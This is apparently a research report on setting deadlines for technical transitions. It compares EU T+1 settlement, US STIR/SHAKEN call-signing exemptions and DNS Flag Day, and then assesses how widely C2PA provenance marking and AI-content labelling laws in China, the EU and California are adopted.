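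The final legal text came late, however. According to ESMA's *Shortening the settlement cycle to T+1 in the EU*, the detailed rules appeared on 14 October 2026 and the guidelines on allocations two days later, less than eight weeks before the first deadline. Firms had known ESMA's proposals for a year, but a cautious firm might have waited for the final wording before paying for new software. In July, A&O Shearman's *ESMA calls on firms to finalise preparations ahead of transition to T+1* (2026) reported that awareness was good but implementation was uneven across countries, sectors and firms.

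Surveys by The ValueExchange, a research firm, had similar results. One found that 83 per cent of firms were actively preparing and 58 per cent had formal plans, more than double the share six months earlier (Asset Servicing Times, *Firms accelerate preparations for the T+1 transition next year, survey finds*). In the UK, only 14 per cent of firms considered themselves compliant in June, sixteen months before the deadline (Investment Week, *Fewer than one-in-seven firms ready for one-day settlements*, 2026). Low early figures predict little about readiness at the deadline when firms tend to finish late.

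Unresolved questions about shared procedures are a more serious warning, because individual firms cannot answer them by working harder. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Oct. 11, 2027, T+1 Start as Securities Lenders Address Gaps* reports that in September, members of a Bank of England committee on securities lending still had recalls of lent shares, the supply of collateral and tax requirements on their agenda. Societe Generale lists different cut-off times for allocations and confirmations, 11 p.m. Central European Time in the EU and 11.59 p.m. UK time in Britain, nearly two hours later, so a firm that trades in both markets will have to test for both.

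## What should happen to those who are not ready?

Some participants will miss any deadline, however long the test window. A convenor can exempt them, help them to comply or stop accommodating them. The United States relied heavily on exemptions when it required phone companies to sign calls in 2021, and five years later only about half of calls arrived with a signature. In 2019, the organisations behind the internet's naming system instead set a date for withdrawing the workarounds that kept other people's faulty servers reachable. Owners repaired most of the important servers, even though the workarounds disappeared much more slowly than planned.

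### How a phone company signs a call

A caller can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, which helps a fraudster to pose as a bank. STIR/SHAKEN, the American system for preventing this, is named after two sets of technical standards. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, describes how it works in a set of proposed rules, the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor, Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026):

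1. The caller's phone company gives the call a grade, called an attestation level, according to what it knows about the caller.
2. It writes the calling number, the grade and its own name into a small digital record, signs the record with a secret key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
3. Any companies that carry the call along the way pass the record on.
4. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with a matching public key, and can use the result to decide whether to label or block the call.

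An A-level attestation means the company knows its customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. With a B, it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right. With a C, it has established neither, usually because the call came from another network. The signature identifies the company that vouched for the call but does not show that the caller is honest.

### Who was exempt

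Congress passed a law in December 2019 that set a deadline of 30 June 2021 and told the FCC to grant extensions for undue hardship. The FCC gave companies with 100,000 lines or fewer two extra years. It reasoned that signing calls would cost them a lot relative to their revenue, few suppliers served them, and prices would probably fall. It also reasoned that a delay would do limited harm because these companies had a small share of subscribers. The FCC later took back one of the two years from small companies that had no network of their own, because it found they were likely to be a source of illegal automated calls.

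A second exemption had no fixed end date. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls over the Internet Protocol (IP), and many companies still had older equipment. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), an earlier proposal, explains that Congress excused the older networks until a way to authenticate their calls was developed and reasonably available. In the meantime, a company could comply by taking part in industry work on a solution.

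This second exemption also hurts companies that sign their calls. An older network anywhere along the route drops the signature, and *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) notes that many calls start on an IP network and still cross an older one. To use invented numbers, if each call passed through four networks and each network had a 15 per cent chance of using old equipment, only 52 per cent of calls would arrive with their original signature. According to the FCC, this loss often wastes the money companies spent on signing, and can lead other companies to block legitimate calls or label them as spam.

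Companies that were exempt because they couldn't sign calls still had to run a programme to limit robocalls and describe it in a public database. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) reports that every provider must now file there, whether or not it signs calls, and that the database has over 11,000 filings. Other companies may not accept calls directly from a provider that is missing from the database. Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025) described a case in which the FCC had removed a group of providers, and no US carrier could carry their traffic unless the FCC let them file again.

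### How many calls arrive signed

The best-known figures come from TransNexus, which sells call-signing software and measures the calls its customers receive. The share of these calls that arrived signed was 44.9 per cent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2026* (2026) and 42.3 per cent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026). It rose to 54.3 per cent, then a record, in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) and to 54.8 per cent in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

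The cause of the rise is unclear. It followed the FCC's May proposal to block some unsigned calls, so some companies may have acted early. But it could also reflect a change in whose calls TransNexus measured, since the company described its customers as "well over a hundred" providers in January and as "hundreds" by April.

There is also a large gap between companies that averages don't show. TNS (2026), a call-analytics firm, found that 85 per cent of traffic between the seven largest carriers was signed in 2025, against 17.5 per cent between smaller ones. It attributes the gap to smaller carriers being slower to replace old networks, and it sells them a service for replacing those networks. Its figures, like those of TransNexus, cover only the traffic it handles.

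The gap already existed in 2023. For that year, TNS (2024) also reported that 85 per cent of calls between the largest carriers were signed, compared with about 17 per cent of their calls to smaller carriers. The 17 per cent and the later 17.5 per cent measure different things, so they don't show a trend. Two years after the small-carrier extension ended in June 2023, most calls between small carriers were unsigned, probably because many of these carriers still had old equipment and could rely on the exemption with no end date.

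### Did robocallers move to the exempt networks?

A company that carries illegal calls has a reason to send them over an older network, which removes the signature and can hide the company's identity. The company can still claim to sign every call. TNS says that robocallers hide their campaigns among smaller carriers. ACA International, which represents debt collectors, and other groups told the FCC that scammers deliberately choose such routes. Debt collectors have an interest in this because phone companies sometimes block their calls too.

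The evidence for a large shift is weak. TransNexus told the FCC that the share of calls arriving signed fell from 49 per cent in October 2024 to 38 per cent in September 2025, and blamed older networks at least partly. Signatures were disappearing, but a company may choose an older route simply because it is cheaper. ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, found that when investigators traced a suspicious call to its source, the originating company had signed it about 65 per cent of the time. If that is typical, most of these callers were not avoiding signatures at the start of the route, although the signature may have disappeared later. Signed calls may also be easier to trace, which would inflate the figure.

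Ending the exemption would not stop companies from giving false grades. In July 2026 the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave 98.6 per cent of those calls an A, according to TransNexus. Across the whole market, the grades are still somewhat informative, since robocalls made up 1.7 per cent of A-level calls and 8.7 per cent of C-level calls. Trusty (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, acknowledged that adherence to the system had "at times been inconsistent". In September the FCC proposed a scorecard of how well each provider deals with illegal robocalls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*).

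### The FCC's plans to end the exemption

In April 2025 the FCC proposed to end the exemption for older networks. Companies would have two years to upgrade to IP or adopt another way of authenticating calls. One method sends the signed record over the internet while the call travels over the old network, and the next company retrieves the record from a shared server. Another sends some of the information with the call, but every pair of neighbouring companies has to agree to trust each other. NCTA, which represents cable companies, had argued that requiring such methods would remove the incentive to upgrade. In response, the FCC proposed to let each company choose, so a company that upgrades would avoid the extra work.

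The FCC's May 2026 proposals would go further by banning companies from deliberately using an older route when they could use an IP one. Companies would also have to block unsigned calls that reach them directly over IP from another domestic provider, except emergency and other public safety calls. Calls from older networks would still get through, and the next company on an IP network would have to sign them with a C.

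This avoids blocking half the country's calls, but a company that wants to hide could stop using IP connections. The FCC raised this possibility and asked how to prevent it. The ban on deliberate routing might help, but regulators would have to prove that a company chose the route on purpose.

Blocking and low grades can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Relay services let deaf people and others with disabilities make calls through an interpreter or captions. Some of these services told the FCC that carriers were already giving their calls low grades, or threatening to treat them as unsigned, because it was unclear whether the services had to sign calls themselves.

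None of this was in force by the summer. The May document described the 2025 plan as pending, and in July the FCC still called the May rules proposals.

### DNS Flag Day

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Each domain has name servers that hold its records, and a program called a resolver looks up those records for users. In 1999 engineers introduced an extension called EDNS, which allows longer messages and new features. A name server that doesn't support EDNS should return an error, so that the resolver can resend the query without EDNS. Some servers didn't reply at all, usually because of a firewall.

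APNIC's *Measuring the impact of DNS Flag Day* (2019) explains that this was a problem because the resolver could not tell whether the server was down, the message had got lost or the server had ignored an EDNS query. As a workaround, makers of resolvers had them wait and then try again without EDNS. This kept faulty domains reachable but made lookups slower. In their talk *DNS flag days (plural!)* (2019), two of the organisers, Špaček and Surý, said that workarounds had also begun to interfere with one another, and that some from 1999 were still causing failures in 2018. Operators who followed the standard bore the burden, and those who didn't had no incentive to change.

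The makers of four widely used DNS programs, BIND, Unbound, PowerDNS and Knot, agreed to remove the workaround from new versions starting on 1 February 2019. The Internet Society announced that Cloudflare, Google, Quad9 and CleanBrowsing, which run public resolvers, had also promised to stop reaching the faulty servers. This required no law because each organisation controlled its own software. As on World IPv6 Day, acting together also reduced the risk of losing users to a competitor.

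Three months before the date, Špaček and Surý's team tested 23 million domains and found that 5.68 per cent would stop working. Ten companies hosted 85 per cent of those, so a few firms could fix most of the problem. A public website let anyone test a domain. ISC, the non-profit that makes BIND, counted about 4.8 million domain tests in January 2019, roughly half of them through the campaign's own site.

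Owners also acted late. ISC's basic tests of the million most popular websites showed a success rate of over 96 per cent at the start of 2017, but the rate improved slowly until the deadline approached, when progress accelerated sharply. In New Zealand, the national registry regularly tested .nz domains and helped to contact the owners of faulty ones, paying particular attention to popular names, including banks, government agencies and media outlets. Castro's *DNS Flag day, the aftermath* reports that the number of .nz domains due to fail fell from over 8,000 to 508.

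The organisers reported no measurable problems afterwards. Špaček and Surý said that support lines stayed silent. Winstead (2019) found in *DNS Flag Day* that the remaining faults seemed to be mostly in parked domains, which are registered but unused.

The day was calm partly because most resolvers did not change on it. Researchers from the software lab NLnet Labs, the Dutch domain registry SIDN and the Rochester Institute of Technology set up a deliberately faulty name server and tested whether about 19,000 resolvers could reach it, in a study published by APNIC. Before the date, 15 per cent already could not, because they had no workaround. That share rose to 42 per cent by June and 43.9 per cent by August, and Google caused most of the increase. Google Public DNS had expected to finish removing the workaround in a week or two, but took until late April. The first version of BIND without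 the workaround came out on 27 February. Winstead's slides listed Cisco's OpenDNS among the supporters, yet all of its resolvers in the researchers' test still had the workaround in August.

ISC conceded that the name "Flag Day" exaggerated how sudden the change would be, but judged that setting a goal date had worked. The late surge in repairs supports that judgment, since most of it happened before many resolvers had changed. It is harder to say how much damage an abrupt cut-off would have done. Many resolvers had already been failing to reach the faulty servers, and no one had noticed, perhaps because a domain often has several servers and a user often has more than one resolver.

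### When to exempt and when to cut off

| | Faulty name servers | Unsigned phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| How many were late | 5.68% of domains, three months before the date | 55% to 58% of calls, in early 2026 |
| Who bore the cost of delay | Resolver operators and users, through slower lookups | People who received false calls, and companies whose signatures disappeared |
| What a repair involved | Usually a firewall or software change | Often replacing network equipment |
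| Who would lose service in a cut-off | Visitors to a small number of active sites | Customers of small carriers and anyone they call |

Whether a cut-off is believable depends mostly on how many participants it would exclude. Resolver operators could accept losing a few unused domains, but no phone company could reject more than half of its incoming calls. If there are too many laggards, a convenor can first apply the cut-off to a narrow group, as the FCC proposed to do by blocking only unsigned calls on IP networks. It can also wait for adoption to rise, although an open-ended exemption gives laggards little reason to comply.

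A cut-off motivates a late firm that can afford the change but has had no reason to make it. If the firm can't afford the change, the cut-off removes it and strands its customers, who may have no other supplier. Emergency calls are an extreme case, and the FCC was right to exempt them from its blocking plan.

An exemption can last longer if it does less harm to others. An AI company that files no incident reports leaves a gap in the data, but it doesn't damage anyone else's reports. With content provenance, however, a single exempt image generator or platform can undermine the work of the companies that comply. Small firms could therefore have longer to join a reporting scheme than to start marking images.

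### Help for small firms

Assistance is the better choice when a firm is willing to comply but lacks the money or staff. American phone companies can pay a specialist to sign calls for them. Under rules that Mintz dates to September 2025, the phone company must still choose the attestation level and have the calls signed with its own certificate. A small company can therefore avoid building a signing system while remaining responsible for the signatures. An AI developer could use the same arrangement to sign provenance records.

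For DNS Flag Day, cheaper help was enough because most repairs were simple. Domain owners could use a free test to check for problems, and registries contacted some of those who had them. A small phone company that had to replace its switches would have needed more help, perhaps a subsidy or a temporary substitute such as sending call signatures over the internet.

Temporary help can give firms a reason to delay. Swift discouraged this by charging banks for its contingency processing and warning that the price could rise. A convenor could offer free help at first and charge for it later, with a waiver for firms that would otherwise have to close. But help will not persuade companies that profit from the old method to change. For example, a carrier that earns money from illegal calls will not sign them honestly just because signing is free.

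### Exemptions that expire

The phone exemptions differed mainly in how they ended. The exemption for small companies had an end date, which the FCC could bring forward for the group it considered most likely to carry illegal calls. The exemption for older networks would end only when the FCC judged that a workable alternative existed. The industry had published standards for two alternatives by 2022, but the FCC did not propose to find them good enough until 2025. Companies that wanted to keep the exemption had an incentive to argue that the alternatives were not ready.

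A third, smaller exemption, for companies that could not get the token they needed to obtain a signing certificate, has outlasted its purpose. FCC staff concluded in December 2022 that access to tokens was no longer a significant barrier, but the FCC did not propose ending the exemption until May 2026, after reviewing the companies that claimed it. In 272 of the 338 filings, the company gave a reason that belonged to a different exemption, and in another 57 it did not adequately explain why it could not get a token. The other nine came from relay services, which the FCC is considering separately.

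The review would have been easier if each company had needed to reapply every year with evidence. The ARPANET's managers did something similar in 1983, when they asked each late site for a conversion schedule and gave nearly every exception an end date. A small AI firm's exemption could likewise lapse unless the firm renews it, and end early if people repeatedly use the firm's products to avoid the rule. The convenor should also check that a firm whose exemption ends cannot claim another with no end date, as many small phone companies apparently could.

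## How far has provenance marking spread, and where is it lost?

An image can lose its provenance record on almost any service that handles it, much as a phone call can lose its signature on any older network along its route. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that drew on earlier projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, develops the main standard for these records. OpenAI, Google and Adobe all attach C2PA records, known as Content Credentials, to AI-generated images, but the records seldom reach the people who view those images online.

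### One image from generator to viewer

Suppose someone uses ChatGPT to make a picture of a flooded street. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) and C2PA's *FAQs* describe what should happen if every program that handles the file follows the standard:

1. The generator writes a manifest, which is a set of statements about the file. It records that the picture is new, that AI generated it, and which tool made it and when.
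2. The generator calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and puts it in the manifest. This ties the manifest to one particular file.
3. The generator signs the manifest with a secret key and embeds it in the file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. If the user crops the picture in an editor that supports the standard, the editor adds a signed record of the crop and a reference to the original.
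5. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on the C2PA's trust list.

The software reports a record as "trusted" if everything matches, but only as "valid" if the signature is sound and the signer is not on the list. The difference matters because anyone can create a certificate. *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* (Wondrasek, 2026) describes how the security researcher Neal Krawetz forged a manifest that contained the camera maker Leica's address. Every tool accepted the signature, and only a site that checked a list of known signers warned that the signer was unknown.

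Even a trusted record covers only what the signer chose to record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that it cannot reveal an edit that nobody logged or establish that the scene was real. The standard also allows a manifest to exclude parts of a file from the hash, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) objects that someone can change those parts without the check failing.

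A legitimate signer can also sign a fake. In September 2025, by Wondrasek's account, a photographer got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane by loading it through the camera's multiple-exposure mode. Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued for that model, which also invalidated the credentials of genuine photographs. Common checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they continued to accept the fake. The camera had signed an image it should have rejected, and the cryptography was never broken, although the C2PA tells the public that faking credentials would require breaking current cryptography.

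### Why add a watermark?

A screenshot of the flooded street is a new file with no manifest. The C2PA therefore recommends combining the manifest with a watermark and a fingerprint. A watermark is an invisible pattern that the generator puts into the picture itself. A fingerprint is a number that software calculates from the picture's appearance and stores in a database, so that someone who finds a copy can look up the original record.

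| Method | What it offers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | A detailed history and an identified signer | Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it |
| Watermark | A small amount of data that can survive a screenshot | People can sometimes remove or forge it, and reading it takes the right detector |
| Fingerprint | A way to find a lost record without changing the file | Matches are only probable, and somebody must have stored the record |

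OpenAI now puts both a provenance manifest and Google's SynthID watermark in images from ChatGPT. Google (2026) announced in May that OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs were adopting SynthID, which Nvidia had already adopted. A watermark that survives can help fact-checkers identify a fake. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reported that when a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread in July, fact-checkers at Snopes found SynthID in it.

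The detectors are less dependable than that case suggests. In January The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot about one image posted by the White House and got contradictory answers. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini seemed to mix up results for files in the same chat. Both problems may come from how the chatbot reports the detector's result rather than from the watermark. More worryingly, Full Fact (2026) found in October that Google's tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, though the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool.

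In August 2026, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large providers of generative AI. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, despite new legal duties to provide one. Of the rest, only one had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own generator.

### How the C2PA replaced its own trust list

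The C2PA has had to move its own adopters to stricter security rules. In the early years, its Verify website, where anyone can check a file, recognised signers from an interim trust list. On 4 June 2025 the C2PA launched a conformance programme under the stricter rules, which assesses products that create records, products that read them, and the authorities that issue certificates. Only authorities on a new official list can issue certificates to the products that pass.

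The C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, as planned. The list had covered only certificates, so no product lost a certification. A company with an old certificate could keep signing until the certificate expired, and anything it signed before then stays valid under the old rules. To move to the official list, the company has to put its product through the assessment and get a new certificate.

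The C2PA has set no date for ending recognition of old certificates, whereas Swift set one for its old payment format. The C2PA said it wanted to encourage upgrades without strict mandates or forcing product teams to move prematurely. Old certificates will therefore go out of use one at a time. Checking the interim list is optional for viewers' software, so the same file can pass in one program and appear to come from an unknown signer in another.

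The replacement for the interim trust list was not quite ready when that list was frozen. SSL.com, which sells certificates, joined the official list in September 2025, according to *SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA* (2025). But it did not announce production-ready certificates until 18 February 2026, when *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026) described it as the first publicly trusted authority to offer them. If that is right, newcomers relying on a public authority could not get a recognised certificate during the first seven weeks of 2026. The C2PA's Verify tool was still using the interim list after the freeze, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*.

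By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed the assessment. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue.

The deployment guidance, which followed on 8 July, is a ten-page guide for organisations that buy or use these products. It advises them to ask suppliers to demonstrate that records attach automatically and survive the buyer's own workflow. This is sensible, because a setting that each employee has to remember will often stay off. Unlike the securities industry's playbook, the guidance has no dates or milestones, and no tasks specifically for social media platforms. Its advice to treat content with missing credentials "cautiously" is of little practical help while nearly all images have none.

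### Members, products and images

Membership figures greatly overstate how widely the standard is used. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes Content Credentials, reported more than 6,000 members in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. Joining does not commit a company to marking its output. Meta sits on the C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator found in March 2026 that the company did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its meta.ai service.

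Product support is growing, mostly in new devices. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony added them to a professional video camera in 2025. Google's Pixel 10 phone attaches them to every photo from its built-in camera app, and 9to5Google reported that Google was extending support to video on the Pixel 8 and later models.

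Apple has built its own system. The iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple (2026) announced in September, has an optional mode in which the camera signs its sensor data. Apple's servers turn the data into a reference image that nobody can alter, which viewers can compare with the published photo. The mode was not available in the EU or China at launch. Apple promised SynthID support for most edited images later in the year, but its announcement did not mention the C2PA. A newsroom may therefore need two systems to check photos from both Pixels and iPhones.

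Few images carry a provenance record. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, regularly checks images from news sites for these records. By 1 July 2026 it had found them in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 per cent, according to its *C2PA content credentials*. Thirteen passed validation. One had an expired certificate, and in the other the image had changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery service recompresses a picture.

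The IPTC does not explain how it chose the sites, so the figure may not represent news sites in general. Four of the 15 images came from the IPTC's own website, which leaves 11 on seven news sites. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, and Adobe, Canva and the IPTC had signed the others, so none had a camera maker's signature. The crawl also counts only records that survived publication, so it can't show how many photographers or illustrators had signed their files.

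Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割* (2026) reported a higher share among images submitted to the Japanese company Uravation's AI image checker, where 5.8 per cent of 31,734 checks involved an image with C2PA data. This probably overstates the share among images in general, because people are more likely to submit an image they already suspect, and some may test pictures they have just generated. The records can identify AI-generated images that visual analysis misses. Among images whose provenance records listed them as AI-generated, Uravation's visual analysis rated only 39.9 per cent as likely to be AI-generated.

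### What happens at upload

The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it to eight social platforms. According to the copy of its article in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the credentials on the video or let users see them. Only YouTube showed any sign that the video was artificial.

A platform can read the provenance record, add its own label and then discard the record, so a test of labels gives better results. In autumn 2025 Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 (33 per cent). Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and every platform except Instagram had improved. The IPTC examined which developers'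 marks each platform recognised.

| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 | Whose marks it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | OpenAI's and Google's, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Some of Meta's |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised marks from two of the three developers, which fits their score of 67 per cent. Much of the failure came from incompatible formats. Meta puts its AI notice in an older kind of photo metadata that LinkedIn does not read. OpenAI and Google both use C2PA manifests but follow different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only the simpler version, which OpenAI uses. The IPTC recommends that AI developers put the notice in both the older metadata and the manifest.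 The two forms would then coexist for a period, with each platform reading whichever it supports.

Some platforms have announced changes since March, so the audit may understate how much they label now. Google is adding checks for Content Credentials and SynthID to its search engine and the Chrome browser. Meta said it would label photos and videos from cameras that attach the credentials, according to Search Engine Journal. TikTok joined the C2PA's steering committee in July, and C2PA (2026) reported that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total also includes items identified by watermarks or labelled by their creators, so it does not show how many were labelled using Content Credentials.

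### Privacy and free expression

A record of where a picture came from can also identify the person who made it. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a review of the C2PA standard for the World Privacy Forum, a research group, found that products may record precise locations and details about creators. It also found that the C2PA's own analysis of possible harms included loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

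*How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells an example of the danger from WITNESS, which generally supports transparency rules for AI. A documentary filmmaker wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her distributors require her to use editing software that supports the standard, and she gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. She may not realise that her footage could now identify her, even though she has used no AI.

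The C2PA replies that its core specification does not support naming people or organisations, to protect privacy. Separate groups are writing extensions that do, for communities that understand the risks. Under the specification, users can also redact some sensitive data, and products should make the feature optional. This answers the charge that the standard requires people to identify themselves. It gives the filmmaker less protection, because she did not choose the software and its maker decides which extensions and settings to include. Even without a name, a time, a place and a camera model can also identify someone.

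Kaye and Dixon also warn that a missing record can itself make people distrust a picture. A photographer who removes the record for safety may look like a forger. The C2PA's advice to be cautious about content without credentials makes this more likely.

Most of these risks come from records of photographs and human editing. A manifest needs to identify only the tool to mark a picture as AI-generated. AI developers could therefore attach records by default while camera makers leave the choice to the photographer, as Apple does. But a photograph without a record would remain impossible to interpret.

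### Which link limits adoption most?

When an image already carries a provenance record, labelling is most likely to fail at the social media platform. Platforms can read the records, since LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in the March audit. But Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind the C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data and sometimes use it only internally, without showing it to users. A platform that displays labels has to deal with complaints about wrong ones, while most of the benefit goes to viewers and other companies.

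Relatively few companies would have to act. Meta, Google, TikTok, Pinterest and Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn) could agree on which versions of the standard they will read and by when, and AI developers could keep writing the older forms until then. The companies could test this beforehand by exchanging sample files. Platforms would also need to keep the provenance record in the file, because a label on LinkedIn disappears when someone downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere.

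Better platforms would not help with images that never had a provenance record. Whether genuine photographs get one depends largely on phone makers. Even if Apple adopted the C2PA's format tomorrow, older phones would keep producing unsigned pictures for years.

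## What happened when governments set dates for labelling AI content?

Several governments now require AI companies to mark AI-generated content, which the companies had been slow to do. China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025. The EU's and California's took effect on 2 August 2026, though the EU gave AI systems already on sale until 2 December to mark their output. Most of the largest developers have committed to marking, but there is much less evidence that the marks reach viewers.

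| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | Providers of generative AI, and organisations that publish deepfakes or certain AI-written text | AI providers with over a million monthly users, then large platforms and device makers |
| Required mark | Visible label and a metadata field | Machine-readable mark on all output, and a visible label on deepfakes and some text | Hidden mark in images, video and audio, with a visible label as an option for users |
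| Notice before the first duty | Under 6 months | 24 months, or 28 for marking by existing systems | About 22 months, including a 7-month postponement |
| Technical standard | Mandatory national standard, published with the rules | Voluntary code, published 53 days before the first date | None of its own, only a reference to industry standards |
| Who enforces it | The internet regulator and other agencies | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The state attorney general, and city and county lawyers |

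### China's single format

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published the labelling rules with three other agencies on 14 March 2025. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, came with them and took effect on the same day as the rules. Drafts of both had been public since September 2024, so firms had almost a year to study the approach but less than six months with the final text.

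An AI service must add two marks. The first is a label that people can see or hear. The standard requires text on an image to be at least 5 per cent as high as the image's shortest side. An audio service can use a spoken notice or the rhythm of the letters "AI" in Morse code. The second mark is a metadata field called AIGC, which records that AI made the content and identifies the service and the item. Watermarks are optional. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must explain that the user is then responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months.

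Platforms must check uploads for the AIGC field. If they find it, they label the post as AI-generated. If the field is missing but the uploader declares that AI made the content, they label the post as "possibly" AI-generated, and if they only detect signs of AI, they label it as "suspected". Platforms must also write their own name or code into the file's metadata.

A single mandatory field avoids the incompatible formats that caused many of the Western platforms' failures in the March 2026 audit. But the standard does not require a digital signature, so anyone with a metadata editor can delete or forge the field. The rules forbid malicious removal but do not help platforms detect it.

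WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and Xiaohongshu all announced labelling functions around the start date. In November 2025 the regulator took action against a group of apps for failures that included missing labels. In February 2026 it reported penalties against more than 13,000 accounts and the removal of over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures show that the regulator is enforcing the rules, but not what share of AI content complies, because they leave out properly labelled content and unlabelled content that inspectors missed. The totals could rise because compliance is getting worse or because inspectors are looking harder.

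### How the EU ended up with two dates

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which supply generative AI, and deployers, which use AI professionally. Under Article 50(2), providers must make sure that software can recognise their systems' output as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and both duties were due to apply two years later.

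In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems until February 2027 to comply with the marking duty. Parliament and the member states agreed on a shorter extension, but law firms differed on which systems it covered. Akin Gump's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026) described a delay until 2 December 2026 for all generative systems. Faegre Drinker (2026) said the extension applied only to systems already on the market before 2 August.

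The second reading is correct. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, four days after Akin Gump's summary. It adds Article 111(4) to the AI Act, which gives providers four extra months to comply with the marking rule in Article 50(2), but only for systems that were on the market before 2 August. The provider of an image generator launched on 3 August had to mark its output from the first day. An advertiser that published a deepfake that day had to disclose it, even if the provider of the tool used to make it did not yet have to mark its output.

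The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems by a year or more, partly because technical standards were late. Official standards for marking AI content were also missing, but companies were already selling products with signed metadata and watermarks, so a short delay was easier to justify.

### What the code asks for

The European Commission published the final code of practice on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts had drafted it with input from companies, researchers and civil society groups. According to its section for providers, no single technique currently meets all four of the law's requirements for most content, so the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images,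 audio, video and text supplied as a document file. The code does not name a metadata format, but IPTC (2026) concluded that only the C2PA's meets its criteria.

Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The code accepts that a watermark may be less reliable in text of this length, and allows a company to restrict the detector to verified experts. One layer of marking is also enough for a generator built into a physical product that prevents its output from leaving the product.

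Two provisions give companies considerable freedom. A signatory may use another technique if it performs at least as well in recognised tests. Until such tests exist, the company can rely on its own tests, subject to review by the authorities. The code also relaxes the duty to keep signing keys secret where secure handling is impossible, for example when a system runs on the user's own computer. Someone who extracted such a key could sign false records with it, so a signature from one of these systems is weaker evidence.

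Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The European Commission and a board of national representatives have nevertheless assessed it as adequate, so signatories can rely on it when a regulator asks how they comply. Other companies have to justify their own methods. The Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that they may have to compare those methods with the code's and may receive more requests for information. This is a small penalty for not signing, but a company that already marks its output can avoid it with very little extra effort.

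About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small and recent companies, according to the European Commission (2026). The list later reached 95 signatories for the providers' section and 192 for the deployers' section, and some organisations signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Midjourney, Adobe and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, are not on the list. Adobe already attaches Content Credentials, so a company that is not on the list may still mark its images.

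### Who can punish a provider in the EU?

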